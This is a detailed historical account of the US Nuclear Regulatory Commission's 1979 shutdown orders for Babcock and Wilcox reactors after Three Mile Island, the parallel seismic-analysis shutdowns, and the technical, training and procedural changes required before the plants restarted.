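Rancho Seco had to stay shut until Denton, as director of reactor regulation, confirmed that the utility had taken the required actions, that its analyses were acceptable and that its procedures were appropriate. The utility also had to make some longer-term changes "as promptly as practicable", but it could restart before finishing them.

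The order took effect immediately. Under US administrative law, an agency must normally warn a licensee and give it a chance to correct the problem before suspending its licence. The agency can skip these steps when public health, interest or safety requires faster action, and the Commission found that this was the case. The utility, or anyone else whose interests the order might affect, had 20 days to request a hearing, but a request would not delay the shutdown.

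### What the orders added to a promise

Rancho Seco had already been shut for nine days when the Commission issued its order, and three other reactors waited longer still.

| Reactor | Position after the agreement | Date of order |
|---|---|---|
| Rancho Seco | Shut down on 28 April | 7 May |
| Oconee 1, 2 and 3 | One unit shut on 28 April, the others due to follow on 12 and 19 May | 7 May |
| Crystal River 3 | Already shut, to stay shut | 16 May |
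| Davis-Besse 1 | Already shut, to stay shut | 16 May |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 1 | Already shut, to stay shut | 17 May |

Under the order, a utility could no longer end the shutdown on its own. A utility that had only written a letter could reconsider, perhaps because its customers were short of power in a hot July, or decide for itself that it had done what it promised. Once the order was in force, restarting without Denton's confirmation would have violated federal law. The NRC could have fined the licensee, asked the Attorney General to seek a court injunction, or acted against the licence. The licence was worth far more to a utility than the fines, which the law then capped at $5,000 for a violation and $25,000 for any 30 days. Senator Alan Simpson told the hearing of a plan to propose higher fines.

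An order also let people other than the utility contest the NRC's decision, which a private exchange of letters between the agency and the utility would not have done. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which the NRC regulates reactors, entitles people whose interests are affected to a hearing when the agency amends or suspends a licence.

The same act gave the NRC the power to issue the orders. Section 161 lets the Commission issue orders to protect health and minimise danger to life or property, including restrictions on how a plant operates. Under section 186 it can revoke a licence if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing it in the first place. The licensee need not have done anything wrong, so the NRC could act on what it had learned from an accident at another company's plant.

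In March the NRC had used a different kind of order for the five plants with the earthquake problem. *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), an Associated Press story in the Fort Myers News-Press, reported that Denton was issuing "show cause" orders. Such an order sets out the agency's case and requires the licensee to explain why the measure should not stand. If the licensee disputes the facts, the agency must defend them. The Babcock and Wilcox licensees had agreed in advance, so the NRC did not have to defend its assessment of the risk against them. This was convenient because the agency could not quantify the risk. But it also meant that nobody on the industry's side tested the staff's reasoning before the orders took effect, and that the terms had to be acceptable to the licensees.

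### The vote

The five commissioners unanimously approved the Rancho Seco and Oconee orders at a public session on 7 May. Chilk, the Commission's secretary, signed the orders the same day and kept a one-page record of the session, *Affirmation Session 79-11* (1979). The orders would apply indefinitely, until the licensees had satisfactorily completed the required actions.

In a footnote, Chilk noted that Peter Bradford had voted for the orders as written but would have preferred them to require a further Commission order before the plants restarted. Under the approved text, Denton could let a reactor restart without another Commission vote.

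Chilk recorded no reasons for Bradford's preference, but there is a good argument for it. The commissioners had taken responsibility for closing the plants because their staff had lost confidence in a design it had previously approved. If the staff then decided alone that its confidence had returned, nobody above it would have checked. But the remaining questions were technical questions about pumps, wiring and procedures, and the commissioners would have depended on the staff's review to answer them. A second vote would have taken time and might have changed nothing, and the majority left the decision with Denton.

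### Oconee's three dates

Duke Power was the only licensee that kept Babcock and Wilcox reactors running after 28 April. It shut Oconee 3 first, while Units 1 and 2 continued to operate under temporary safeguards. Denton told the Senate that NRC staff had agreed to two measures. Duke would station an operator at each auxiliary feedwater pump to make sure it started, and would set the valves by hand so that each unit's pumps could supply the other units. Denton considered this satisfactory for the short term, about two months.

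These measures fitted the problem fairly well. A person stationed beside the pump could act at once, whereas the steam generators would boil dry before someone could walk from the control room and find out why the pump had not started. If a pump failed at one of the connected units, that unit could draw water from its neighbours. Rancho Seco, with a single reactor, could not do this. But the measures did not address the missing direct trip, and they depended on people, whose reliability was one of the things the staff doubted.

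The delay allowed one unit to run for 14 more days and the other for 21. At roughly 850 megawatts each, those 35 reactor-days could produce about 700,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. The delay also added a modest risk. At the staff's rate of feedwater losses, there was about a one-in-six chance that at least one of the two units would lose its main feedwater in those weeks and need the people stationed at the pumps.

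Did the need for power influence the schedule? People outside the NRC worried about the power supply. Time's *Nixing Nukes* warned of losing generating capacity at the start of summer, when demand rises sharply. The president of Mississippi Power and Light, a sister company of the licensee at Arkansas Nuclear One, sent a telegram about the closures and the margin left for the summer peak. The NRC told the person who had forwarded the telegram that the orders were a response to safety concerns. In March, Denton had said of the earthquake shutdowns that the NRC was not allowed to weigh the economic and social effects of its safety actions. A federal appeals court took a similar view in 1987, ruling that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires.

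Denton's testimony about the role of economics was not quite consistent. When Hart asked how far economics had played a part, Denton answered "none". When Simpson asked about economics, energy and blackouts together, Denton said they were not "primary considerations", which leaves room for secondary ones. The technical case for Oconee was sound enough on its own. Still, if safety had been the only consideration, the simplest course would have been to stop all three units on 28 April. The plan the licensee and staff settled on also kept most of Duke's nuclear capacity running while the first unit was out.

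After the orders came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the Commission to reconsider immediately and to shut down Oconee 1 and 2 at once. It said the order to Duke would achieve only "a measure of improvement" in the units' vulnerability to feedwater disturbances. The objection has some force, because the Commission had found that Rancho Seco should not run without the five changes, while two reactors of the same basic design were running without them.

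Duke used the interval to work on one reactor at a time. The Raleigh *News & Observer* reported on 11 May that a nuclear unit would resume operation soon, and on 12 May that Duke was getting ready to close the second, according to headlines preserved on the State Library of North Carolina's *N&O Index Card*.

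## Why did the shutdown stop at one maker's reactors?

The May orders covered seven of the country's 70 licensed reactors. Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and General Electric had designed nearly all the rest. The NRC shut none of those because of Three Mile Island and sent their licensees bulletins instead. By the NRC's count, its inspection office issued nine bulletins between 1 April and 26 July 1979, and their contents varied with the type of reactor. In May the agency also set up a task force to study feedwater losses and small breaks at plants of every make.

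### Which lessons applied to everyone

Much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island could have happened in any pressurized water reactor. A relief valve can stick open in any maker's reactor, and the pressurizer in any of them can mislead a crew into turning off high-pressure injection.

At many Westinghouse plants, designers had built the same mistaken assumption into the automatic controls. Injection started automatically only when the pressure and the pressurizer level were both low. In an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, where the level stayed high, it might not have started. In April the NRC told the licensees of these plants to change the circuits so that low pressure alone would start injection. Babcock and Wilcox reactors already worked that way, so their design was safer on this point.

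General Electric's boiling water reactors boil water in the reactor vessel itself, so they have no steam generators that could dry out and no pressurizer whose readings could mislead operators. Instruments measure the water level in the vessel directly. The advice about checking valves and not overriding safety equipment still applied to them.

The five design features set Babcock and Wilcox reactors apart, and the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* records the staff's conclusion that the resulting sensitivity was unique to them. The same kind of accident was possible in other makers' reactors, but the staff thought new instructions to operators were enough there because those plants depended less on operators acting within a minute or two.

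One NRC engineer doubted part of the evidence for this distinction. On 7 May, the day the Commission approved the first orders, Anderson (1979), in *Frequency of Occurrence of Feedwater Transients*, warned that the staff's comparisons between makers might be misleading. The staff had counted licensees' event reports, but licensees had to report a feedwater disturbance only if it led to a violation of the plant's operating limits. Anderson thought that disturbances led to violations more often at Babcock and Wilcox plants. If so, the count exaggerated how often these plants lost feedwater compared with the others. The count would still fit the claim that each loss affected them more, since a plant that reacts more sharply will break its limits more often. The engineering is therefore stronger evidence for singling them out than the count is.

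### The petition against every pressurized water reactor

On 29 March, the day after the accident, the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, a Pennsylvania group, asked the NRC to suspend the licence of every pressurized water reactor immediately. William Lochstet, the group's secretary, argued from the NRC's rule that each reactor must have emergency cooling that keeps the fuel below a set temperature in a range of assumed accidents, including a complete break of the largest pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island had begun with something much less severe, yet fuel had melted. He concluded that the calculations behind that plant's licence were invalid, and so were those behind all the others.

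Under NRC rules, anyone may petition the agency to act against a licence. Denton (1979), in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)*, acknowledged Lochstet's petition on 23 November, almost eight months after it was made, and promised a decision "within a reasonable time". Denton (1981), in *Director's Decision Under 10 C.F.R. 2.206*, refused the petition on 29 May 1981.

Denton's main reason was that the operators had overridden the emergency cooling. NRC investators estimated that an average of only about 25 gallons a minute reached the reactor in the first three hours. Battelle Columbus Laboratories, a research contractor, calculated that without the operators' intervention the flow would have stayed above 800 gallons a minute, which would have kept the core under water and the fuel's metal casing from heating up. Babcock and Wilcox's own analysis of similar leaks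 showed that half the pumps' full flow would be enough to keep the core covered.

This answers Lochstet's inference, because the calculations predicted what would happen if the pumps ran, and the operators had reduced their flow. But the defence also shows a gap in the rule, which required licensees to assume only the worst single equipment failure. Denton argued that nobody could analyse every combination of failures and errors because the number of combinations is limitless. That is true, but this combination had already occurred in 1977, when the Davis-Besse crew shut off injection while the relief valve was stuck open.

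Denton also relied on work the NRC had required after the accident. Makers, consultants and agency staff had analysed hundreds of small breaks and other disturbances, and licensees had trained their operators not to cut injection too early. This work supported letting the reactors run in 1981, but it is much weaker evidence that they were safe enough on the day Lochstet wrote. All but the Babcock and Wilcox plants had kept running while the petition was undecided.

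The reasons for the refusal do not explain why only the Babcock and Wilcox plants were shut, since their emergency cooling met the same rule. The NRC shut them because they were likely to need their backups more often and more quickly than other reactors.

### Was the maker's name too broad?

Grouping reactors by maker had a weak point, because a reactor's maker was little guide to how likely its auxiliary, or backup, feedwater was to fail. Babcock and Wilcox supplied the reactor and its steam generators, but the utility and its architect-engineer, the firm that designs the rest of a plant, were responsible for the backup feedwater, so the systems differed. Davis-Besse had two pumps, both driven by steam, while Three Mile Island 2 had three, and Oconee's units could draw water from one another.

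Grouping reactors by maker identified plants that badly needed backup feedwater, because the steam generators at all seven Babcock and Wilcox reactors would boil dry soon after the main supply failed. To group plants by the quality of their backup, or auxiliary, feedwater systems instead, the NRC would have had to rank those systems at every pressurized water reactor in the country. In April, the staff had no reliability figures even for the Babcock and Wilcox plants.

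Davis-Besse was the hardest plant to group with the other Babcock and Wilcox reactors, because the NRC had made a partial exception for it when describing the design. But it had the same small water reserve and also lacked a direct trip, and the agency kept it shut. Although the NRC chose which reactors to shut down by their maker, it issued separate orders to fit the required work to conditions at each plant.

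### Five reactors and one computer program

On 13 March, two weeks before the accident, the NRC had ordered the shutdown of five reactors from three makers: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. Westinghouse had designed three of them, Combustion Engineering one and General Electric one. They shared an architect-engineer, Stone and Webster, which had calculated whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. The NRC told other licensees that the firm had used the same subroutine, SHOCK 2, for all five.

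An earthquake shakes a plant sideways and up and down, and the program calculated the load on a pipe from each movement separately. It then added the two with their plus and minus signs, so that opposite loads cancelled out. But the two peaks need not come at the same moment, and the program had not tracked them through time. Newer programs take the square root of the sum of the squares. With invented loads of +10 and −7, the results are:

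- **old method:** 10 − 7 = 3
- **newer method:** √(10² + 7²) ≈ 12.2

A designer who relied on the old result could have chosen a pipe support for a quarter of the load it might have to bear.

The mistake came to light over several months. The chronology in the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* begins in October 1978, when Beaver Valley's licensee reported some overstressed pipes and blamed hand calculations. The problem was traced to valves that were heavier than the designers had assumed. An NRC inspector kept asking why two computer programs gave different answers, and at a meeting on 8 March 1979 the staff learned that the older program let loads cancel each other out. The NRC later wrote that the delay had troubled it, and in May it held an inspection to determine whether anyone had broken the defect-reporting rule.

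Beaver Valley's licensee stopped the reactor the day after the meeting, and NRC staff spent the weekend in Stone and Webster's Boston offices checking designs. In its order for Surry 1, the NRC explained that the firm had used "the same revision of the same computer code" there, so the staff expected a similar problem. The NRC gave the licensee 48 hours to shut the reactor down. Before restarting it, the licensee had to recalculate the loads on the affected safety piping with a sound program and correct whatever failed. Surry 2 was already shut for repairs and had to stay shut.

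These reactors had to stop within days, although four Babcock and Wilcox reactors ran for a month after a real accident. In its written answer to Hart, the NRC rated the earthquake risk at least as high as the Babcock and Wilcox risk. One earthquake could break a reactor's cooling pipes and also disable the emergency system meant to replace the lost water, whereas a repeat of Three Mile Island required several failures in sequence.

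Strong earthquakes were much rarer than feedwater losses, but the risk they posed could have been as great. Denton had told Congress that the chance of an earthquake stronger than the plants' design limit was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 a year at each site. Babcock and Wilcox reactors lost their feedwater about twice a year. An earthquake with a one-in-1,000 chance each year that defeats every backup is as dangerous as two feedwater losses a year if the backups all fail together one time in 2,000. Nobody knew how often the backups would fail in either case. The NRC also wrote that no single event was known to endanger the Babcock and Wilcox design, which was too generous because the dropped light bulb at Rancho Seco had shown otherwise. It described a failure of auxiliary feedwater to start as unlikely, but gave no figure.

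The March order shut down four reactors that had been running, and replacing their power cost about $1.3 million a day, based on the utilities' figures. The NRC released Maine Yankee on 24 May and the other three in August, so the total was roughly $160 million if each stood idle until its release. Jack Devanney, a blogger and critic of the NRC, puts the cost at $350 million or more and argues that the agency should have let the plants run until the next planned outage and strengthen the supports then. His figure assumes 180,000 extra barrels of oil a day. *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (Kenneke, 1979) reported Energy Department estimates that add up to about 92,000 for the four reactors.

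Devanney's alternative was legally possible. Kenneke, who headed the NRC's policy office, told the commissioners they could let plants run until a repair deadline if this created no undue risk. But neither the agency nor the licensees were weighing the risk against the cost, partly because the effects of a severe earthquake were hard to predict.

### Design, tool or defect

Both shutdowns began with a feature the reactors shared. The search that followed the March order gave the NRC another basis for choosing which reactors to stop. On 14 April the NRC's *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) alerted licensees to the suspect programs, and by October the agency had found that the same method of adding loads had been used for 25 operating reactors.

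| Reactors | Use of the faulty method | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Surry 1 and 2 | Extensive | NRC order to shut down or stay shut |
| Maine Yankee | 19 pipe lines; at first thought extensive | NRC order to shut down |
| Brunswick 1 and 2 | Extensive | Licensee shut them voluntarily |
| Indian Point 3 | Extensive | Shut for refuelling; work due before restart |
| Salem 1 | Extensive | NRC sent an "immediate action letter" |
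| Sixteen others | Limited, such as the main reactor loop or a few lines | No shutdown for this error |

A shared tool is easy to trace because the firm that used it has records, and the regulator can act before an accident. But a plant that used the tool is not necessarily weak. Maine Yankee's licensee recalculated its pipes and reported that none needed modification, while Beaver Valley needed changes to six supports and a few other parts. Checking only plants that used the tool can also miss others that added loads the same way. Parts of the industry had accepted that method before the NRC published guidance in December 1974, and the agency had not gone back to check older plants.

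After an accident at one plant, a regulator has reason to act on others of the same design, even if it cannot yet identify a broken part in any of them. But it has to show that the design contributed to the accident, not just that the plants share a feature. In 1979, the NRC took four weeks to show this. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, which began when an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, a petitioner asked the NRC to suspend the licences of all General Electric reactors with the same Mark I containment. The NRC's *In the Matter of All Operating Reactor Licensees With Mark I Containments* (2015) announced a decision almost four years later, and the NRC never imposed the suspension.

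An observed defect is the most precise ground for a shutdown, because the regulator stops only the plants where someone has found the fault and can judge how serious it is. The sixteen reactors in the last row of the table benefited from this precision. However, plants keep running during the search for a defect, and inspectors have to know what to look for. A known defect also does not always require a shutdown. In April, new pressure settings had dealt with the Babcock and Wilcox relief valves while the reactors ran.

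## What had to change before the reactors could run again?

By the time the last Babcock and Wilcox reactors shut down, the licensees had already changed the pressure settings for the relief valve and the reactor trip, leaving the five actions in the May orders. The NRC worded these briefly and relied on the licensees' letters for the detail. For auxiliary feedwater at Rancho Seco, it ordered the utility to carry out nine items the utility had listed on 27 April. The NRC (1979) checked the work item by item in *Evaluation of Licensee's Compliance with the NRC Order Dated May 7, 1979*, finished on 27 June.

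### More reliable auxiliary feedwater

The plants started with different pumps. Each of Oconee's linked units had only one steam-driven pump of its own. Crystal River and Arkansas Nuclear One each had one steam-driven pump and one electric pump, and Davis-Besse had two steam-driven pumps. Rancho Seco had one pump with both a steam turbine and an electric motor, and one with only a motor.

The type of pump matters most when a plant loses outside power, which can also stop the main feedwater. A steam-driven pump can keep working, but an electric pump needs a circuit that the plant's emergency diesel generators can supply. At Rancho Seco the electric pump started automatically, but if outside power failed, an operator had to switch it to a diesel-backed circuit by hand. The other pump had both a turbine and a motor, and if the turbine failed, an operator had to connect the motor in the same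 way. The utility wrote a procedure for both jobs and trained its operators to follow it. Both jobs required special keys, which the utility kept in an office next to the control room.

The NRC accepted this arrangement, although it relied on people to do something that wiring could have done automatically. A crew fetching keys could hardly finish before the steam generators boiled dry, one to two minutes after a reactor trip, so the arrangement was safe only if the core could survive for some time with dry steam generators. Babcock and Wilcox was working on that question at the same time.

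Another item addressed the mistake that blocked auxiliary feedwater at Three Mile Island, where staff had closed two valves for a pump test. During quarterly tests at Rancho Seco, one valve sent the pumped water back to its tank instead of to the steam generators. The utility now had to station an operator at that valve, in constant contact with the control room. The operator would close the valve when told to, or if contact was lost, sending the water to the steam generators. After any test or maintenance, the utility had to make a further check that every valve was back in position.

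The utility also had to show that its pumps could deliver enough water. Babcock and Wilcox calculated that Rancho Seco needed about 760 gallons a minute to remove decay heat at 4.5 percent of full power, plus the heat that the main reactor pumps add to the water. That much cold water carries away roughly 130 megawatts as it warms and boils. In tests, each of the two pumps delivered at least 780 gallons a minute, so either could do the job alone, with little to spare. The Arkansas plant had a wider margin. Arkansas Power and Light told the NRC in a letter of 21 May that the plant needed 550 gallons a minute according to the latest analysis, down from an earlier figure of 624. In tests during the plant's first start-up, the flow had been at least 672 gallons a minute.

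Operators also needed to know whether water was reaching the steam generators. Rancho Seco's staff clamped an ultrasonic meter to each of the two supply lines. The meter sends sound through the pipe, works out the flow from how the moving water affects it, and displays the result in the control room. The utility accepted readings within 20 percent of the calculated flow, so the meters could not confirm the small margin between 760 and 780 gallons a minute. But they could show when the pumps were running without delivering any water to the steam generators, which the crew at Three Mile Island had missed.

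Smaller changes helped the crew keep track of the system:

- New alarms in the control room signalled each condition that would start auxiliary feedwater, such as low pressure at both main feedwater pumps.
- Emergency procedures told the operators to check at once that the pumps had started, that water was flowing and that the steam generator levels were right.
- The supply tank held enough water for about 24 hours. When an alarm showed that it was nearly empty, the operators had about 40 minutes to open a path to the plant's reservoir by working four valves by hand.

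### Feedwater without the control system

The integrated control system could disrupt both feedwater supplies. Replacing it would have taken far longer than a few weeks, so the NRC had the licensees give operators a way to control feedwater without it.

The preferred method at Rancho Seco was for the operator to close the auxiliary feedwater valves run by the integrated control system, start the pumps, and then set the water level with separate safety-grade bypass valves, which had their own motors and controls. The bypass valves also opened fully on the emergency signal that starts high-pressure injection, so the steam generators would get water even if nobody had yet noticed the fault.

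The utility then tested how the ordinary control valves would respond to a loss of compressed air or of their control signal. Both opened fully without compressed air, while losing the control signal moved one to half open and the other to 60 percent. Either failure would therefore let water through, but it could let through too much and cool the reactor too fast, as had happened at Rancho Seco in 1978. The utility trained operators to take over the bypass valves by hand after an emergency signal.

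In the staff's risk formula, this procedure makes losing the main feedwater less likely to lead to losing the backup. If operators bypassed the system successfully nine times in ten, the illustrative accident rate given earlier would fall from 0.0027 to 0.00045 per reactor-year. Nobody had measured how often they would succeed, so the procedure reduced the risk by an unknown amount.

NRC staff walked through the procedure with operators at the plant. A full demonstration required a hot reactor making steam, so the utility agreed to do it after restart, at less than 15 percent power. Arkansas Power and Light had to do a similar test while its reactor was running.

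### An earlier trip and a later relief valve

The April changes to the pressure settings were simple, and they reversed the order of events when the pressure rose.

| Reactor pressure (psi) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2,155 | 2,155 |
| Relief valve opens | 2,255 | 2,450 |
| Reactor trips on high pressure | 2,355 | 2,300 |

Suppose a reactor loses its feedwater and the pressure starts to climb. With the old settings, the relief valve opened after a rise of 100 psi and the reactor tripped after a rise of 200. With the new settings, the reactor trips first, after a rise of 145 psi, and the valve opens only if the pressure climbs another 150. The pressure should level off before then because the nuclear reaction has stopped. The NRC expected that a loss of feedwater or a turbine trip, both of which had previously opened the valve, would no longer do so during the initial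 rise in pressure.

The change had drawbacks. The relief valve now opened only slightly before the safety valves, which open at about 2,500 psi, and operators have no block valve to shut if a safety valve sticks open. With the lower trip setting, the reactor would also shut down in some disturbances that it used to keep running through.

The new direct trip was meant to act before the pressure had risen much. Rancho Seco's utility added a circuit that tripped the reactor when the turbine tripped or both main feedwater pumps failed. An existing relay detected the turbine trip, and a new switch at the outlet of each feedwater pump detected low pressure there. The circuit was "hard-wired", meaning that fixed wiring carried the signal straight to the breakers that drop the control rods.

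At Three Mile Island, a reactor trip triggered by the turbine would have happened about six seconds sooner and saved roughly a fifth of the water in the steam generators.

The utility built the new trip from control-grade parts, which it could install quickly, and had to show that they would not interfere with the existing safety-grade trip. Each breaker had two coils. The safety-grade trip worked by cutting power to one, so a failed power supply would also trip the reactor. The new trip worked by sending battery power to the other, so it would not work if the battery supply failed, but the old trip still would. The utility promised to test the new circuit every month.

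Operators could switch off the part of the circuit that detected a loss of feedwater, because the pumps' pressure is also low during startup and shutdown. The shift supervisor kept the key, and an alarm on the main control board showed when the circuit was off.

The new switches responded only to failing pumps. If a fault in the integrated control system closed the feedwater valves while the pumps kept running, the pressure at the pumps would probably stay up, and the reactor would keep running until the high-pressure trip shut it down.

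The changes also could not keep the relief valve shut in every case. After a trip, the reactor water cools and shrinks, and the falling pressure may start high-pressure injection. The injection pumps can then raise the pressure until the valve opens. The NRC expected operators to stop the injection before that happened. The valve might also open if control rods moved out of the core by mistake, or if someone accidentally diluted the boron in the reactor water. Both events raise the reactor's power without any loss of feedwater, and the new settings did not change how often they would open the valve.

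### How long could the core go without feedwater?

Babcock and Wilcox sent its new study of small breaks to the NRC on 7 May, the day of the first orders, and kept adding to it until 24 May. The study covered the company's reactors with 177 fuel assemblies, which included all the plants in the shutdown.

The difficult cases were the very small breaks that Carlyle Michelson had warned about. Here, that meant holes of less than 0.04 square feet, the area of a round hole about 2.7 inches across. The company's engineers found that the steam generators, high-pressure injection and action by the operators would together keep the core cool.

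They then analyzed a harder case, with a hole of 0.01 square feet, about 1.4 inches across, and a loss of all feedwater. In one calculation, the feedwater never returned, and the operators started high-pressure injection after 20 minutes. In another, the feedwater returned after 20 minutes. The water did not fall below the top of the core in either calculation. The cladding, the metal casing around the fuel, stayed below 800°F, which is about 200 degrees hotter than the reactor water in normal operation. The NRC's rules allowed up to 2,200°F. The agency relied on these results at both Rancho Seco and Arkansas.

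The staff concluded more generally that if a reactor lost all its main feedwater, the core would remain covered even with the relief valve stuck open, as long as auxiliary feedwater or two high-pressure injection pumps started within 20 minutes. The steam generators might boil dry in two minutes, but the operators would have another 18 minutes to find a closed valve or fetch the keys for an electric pump. This was the best answer yet to the worry about the small water reserve, and it made Rancho Seco's manual power connections easier to defend.

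But at Three Mile Island, injection had started after about two minutes and auxiliary feedwater after eight, either of which met the 20-minute condition. The core still melted because the operators cut the injection back. The favourable result therefore held only if the crew left the injection running, so its value depended on the new operating instructions.

The instructions also covered what to do if all feedwater failed and did not come back. Operators would run two injection pumps and let the heat out by opening the relief valve themselves and keeping it open, although the licensees had just spent weeks making that valve open less often.

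Pumping cold water into a hot reactor under high pressure might also crack the steel vessel. In Babcock and Wilcox reactors, vent valves inside the vessel let hot water leaving the core mix with the cold water coming in. The company calculated that these valves would open before the temperature difference reached 150°F and that the mixed water would be warm enough to protect the steel.

The operators could not check this with the usual thermometers, because those were in pipes where the water might not be moving. The company recommended using thermometers at the top of the core. The NRC accepted the reasoning for restart but still wanted studies of how reliably a crew could restore auxiliary feedwater after it failed. Babcock and Wilcox also agreed to provide a detailed report on the vessel's metal. The reactors could run before the studies and the report were finished.

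### New rules for stopping the injection

At Rancho Seco, the operators had to keep high-pressure injection at its maximum flow until the plant met one of two conditions:

1. The low-pressure emergency pumps were supplying more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the plant had been stable for 20 minutes.
2. The water in all the pipes to and from the reactor was at least 50°F below its boiling point. If the margin later shrank below 50°F, the operators had to start the injection again.

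The boiling point depends on the pressure, so the operators had to look at the temperature and the pressure together. When the water at Three Mile Island began to boil, it was at 584°F and about 1,350 psi. At that pressure, a crew following the new rule would have had to leave the pumps on until the water had cooled to 534°F or below, however high the pressurizer level was.

The margin also gave operators a clear point at which to stop. After a trip, the reactor water is typically around 550°F and has a margin of 50 degrees once the pressure is above about 1,530 psi, more than 900 psi below the relief valve's new setting. An attentive crew therefore had plenty of room to turn the pumps down before the valve opened.

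In its bulletin of 5 April, the NRC had also required at least 20 minutes of injection before operators relied on the 50-degree margin. Rancho Seco's procedure no longer contained that minimum, probably because a crew injecting for a fixed time could refill the reactor and force the relief valve open. Under the new rule, operators had to understand the state of the water, which is harder than timing the injection but more directly related to protecting the core.

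Babcock and Wilcox issued guidelines for small breaks on 5 May, and the NRC's staff had the company revise them. Each utility then had to turn the guidelines into procedures for its own plant. Rancho Seco's main emergency procedure now had separate instructions for a leak small enough for the ordinary make-up pump to replace the lost water, a small break too large for that pump, and a large rupture.

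Operators had to memorize the first steps of the written procedure, but they consulted it for later steps. The utility also revised all its emergency procedures so that operators would check a second instrument before trusting an important reading. An NRC reviewer went through the small-break procedure in the control room and confirmed that the operators could reach the instruments and controls they needed.

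### Replaying the accident

The orders required only one person in the control room to have simulator training on the accident. At Rancho Seco this had to be a senior operator, while at Arkansas it could be any licensed operator. Both utilities arranged to send all their operators to the training.

The session began with a class on the accident. The instructors then ran the accident on the simulator as it had happened, including the mistakes. Next, they restarted it and had the operators bring the plant under control using several methods. At Rancho Seco the operators also practised other disturbances in which the pressure fell and the reactor water came close to boiling.

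In the sessions, operators saw low pressure together with a high pressurizer level, a combination the crew at Three Mile Island had never seen, and practised responding to it. The additional disturbances were valuable because a session built around one accident could have taught operators to recognise little besides that accident.

Arkansas Power and Light gave the NRC a breakdown of its training time:

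| Training at Arkansas | Hours |
|---|---|
| Lecture on the accident | 1½ |
| Simulator course: class | 1½ to 2 |
| Simulator course: demonstration | ½ |
| Simulator course: practice | 2 to 2½ |
| Changed emergency procedures | 1 to 1½ |
| Small breaks and changes to the plant | 4 |

Each person received about 11 or 12 hours of training in total, and operators spent no more than two and a half of those hours practising at the controls. That was a lot of time for one type of accident, but little compared with the training an operator needs to qualify.

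Both utilities gave their operators written tests. At Rancho Seco, anyone who scored under 90 percent could not perform licensed duties until they had trained further and scored at least 90 percent on a different, equivalent test. Arkansas gave a 16-question test and reported that 17 people scored above 90 percent and nobody scored below 80. It also had the consultant NUS and Babcock and Wilcox audit the training. Each company interviewed six operators and reported favourable initial results. Babcock and Wilcox's audit is weaker evidence because the company had provided some of the training.

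The NRC's staff gave their own oral examinations. At Arkansas they questioned nine of the 27 licensed staff. A sample of that size would very probably reveal a widespread misunderstanding, but it could miss a few weak individuals. If three of the 27 had misunderstood something, a random sample of nine would have missed all three about 28 percent of the time.

Nearly three months after the accident at Three Mile Island, as Rancho Seco prepared to restart, the auditors questioned seven of the plant's 14 shift operators. The operators were weak on how to confirm that natural circulation was working, and several misunderstood how the accident had begun. The utility and a training contractor gave further instruction on both points, and the NRC confirmed this before it allowed the plant to restart. The auditors judged that the operators otherwise knew enough to handle a similar accident.

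### Arkansas restarts, and stops again

Arkansas Nuclear One was already shut down when its utility promised the changes on 11 May, and the order of 17 May kept it shut. The utility described its work in a submission dated the same day and in five more letters, the last on 29 May. The NRC allowed the plant to restart on 31 May.

In his letter of release, Harold Denton found all five actions satisfactory and listed what the utility still had to do. It had to demonstrate manual control of auxiliary feedwater with the reactor at power. It had agreed to display at least 16 readings of the water temperature at the top of the core before starting up, and 16 more by 31 October. It also had to supply a schedule for the longer-term work within 30 days.

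The utility also had seven days to propose new technical specifications, the part of a licence that states which equipment must be working while the reactor runs and how often staff must test it. The proposals had to cover the direct trip, the changes to auxiliary feedwater, its capacity, and the arrangements for controlling it without the integrated control system. Without them, a plant could pass its restart review and later run with the new equipment out of order. Until the NRC approved the new specifications, Denton held the utility to the terms of the order.

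The restart lasted two days. According to the NRC's *Order Authorizing Resumption of Operation*, the agency's resident inspector found on 2 June that someone had locked out the automatic start of auxiliary feedwater. The plant was in hot shutdown, so the reactor was hot but the nuclear reaction had not started.

The NRC explained in a letter to a congressman that plant staff had set the control switches so that auxiliary feedwater would not start automatically while they tested valves in the main feedwater system. The written procedure did not mention this step, so it did not tell anyone to reverse it afterwards. If the switches had stayed that way, the plant could have reached full power without an automatic backup.

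This closely resembled the mistake at Three Mile Island, where staff had also disabled the backup for a test and then lost track of it. The utility had just satisfied the NRC on the reliability of auxiliary feedwater, the emergency procedures and the operators' understanding of the accident. The review had concentrated on how the crew would respond to an emergency, but the error came from a routine test of another system. Routine errors like this were among the main dangers because the plant's steam generators held so little water.

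The NRC ordered the plant back into cold shutdown the same day and set broader conditions than before. The utility had to review how it wrote and approved procedures for every type of operation, check that existing procedures included every step needed for safety, and make sure that staff followed them without adding steps of their own. An NRC task force arrived on 4 June. The NRC authorised a second restart on 15 June, after its inspectors had confirmed the work.

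The inspector at the plant found the problem before the reactor was producing power, so it was not yet dangerous. A reviewer reading the utility's letters could not have found it, because no procedure gave the switches' positions.

### What the licensees could leave for later

The NRC let the reactors restart with much of the work unfinished. Its orders described the remaining work as long-term, and the staff added to it as they reviewed each plant.

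| Subject | Done before restart | Left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary feedwater | Tests, flow meters, alarms and procedures | Further changes to equipment and studies of reliability |
| Integrated control system | A manual way around it | An analysis of how it could fail |
| Direct reactor trip | A control-grade circuit | Safety-grade equipment |
| Small breaks | Calculations of the main cases and instructions for operators | More detailed calculations and the study of the vessel |
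| Relief and safety valves | New pressure settings | Studies of how often they open and how reliably they work |
| Operators | Simulator sessions, tests and audits | Continuing training and drills |

The division was easy to justify for the direct trip. A control-grade circuit supplied most of the benefit at once, and the older safety-grade trip backed it up. Designing and ordering safety-grade equipment would have kept the reactors shut down much longer and reduced the risk only a little more.

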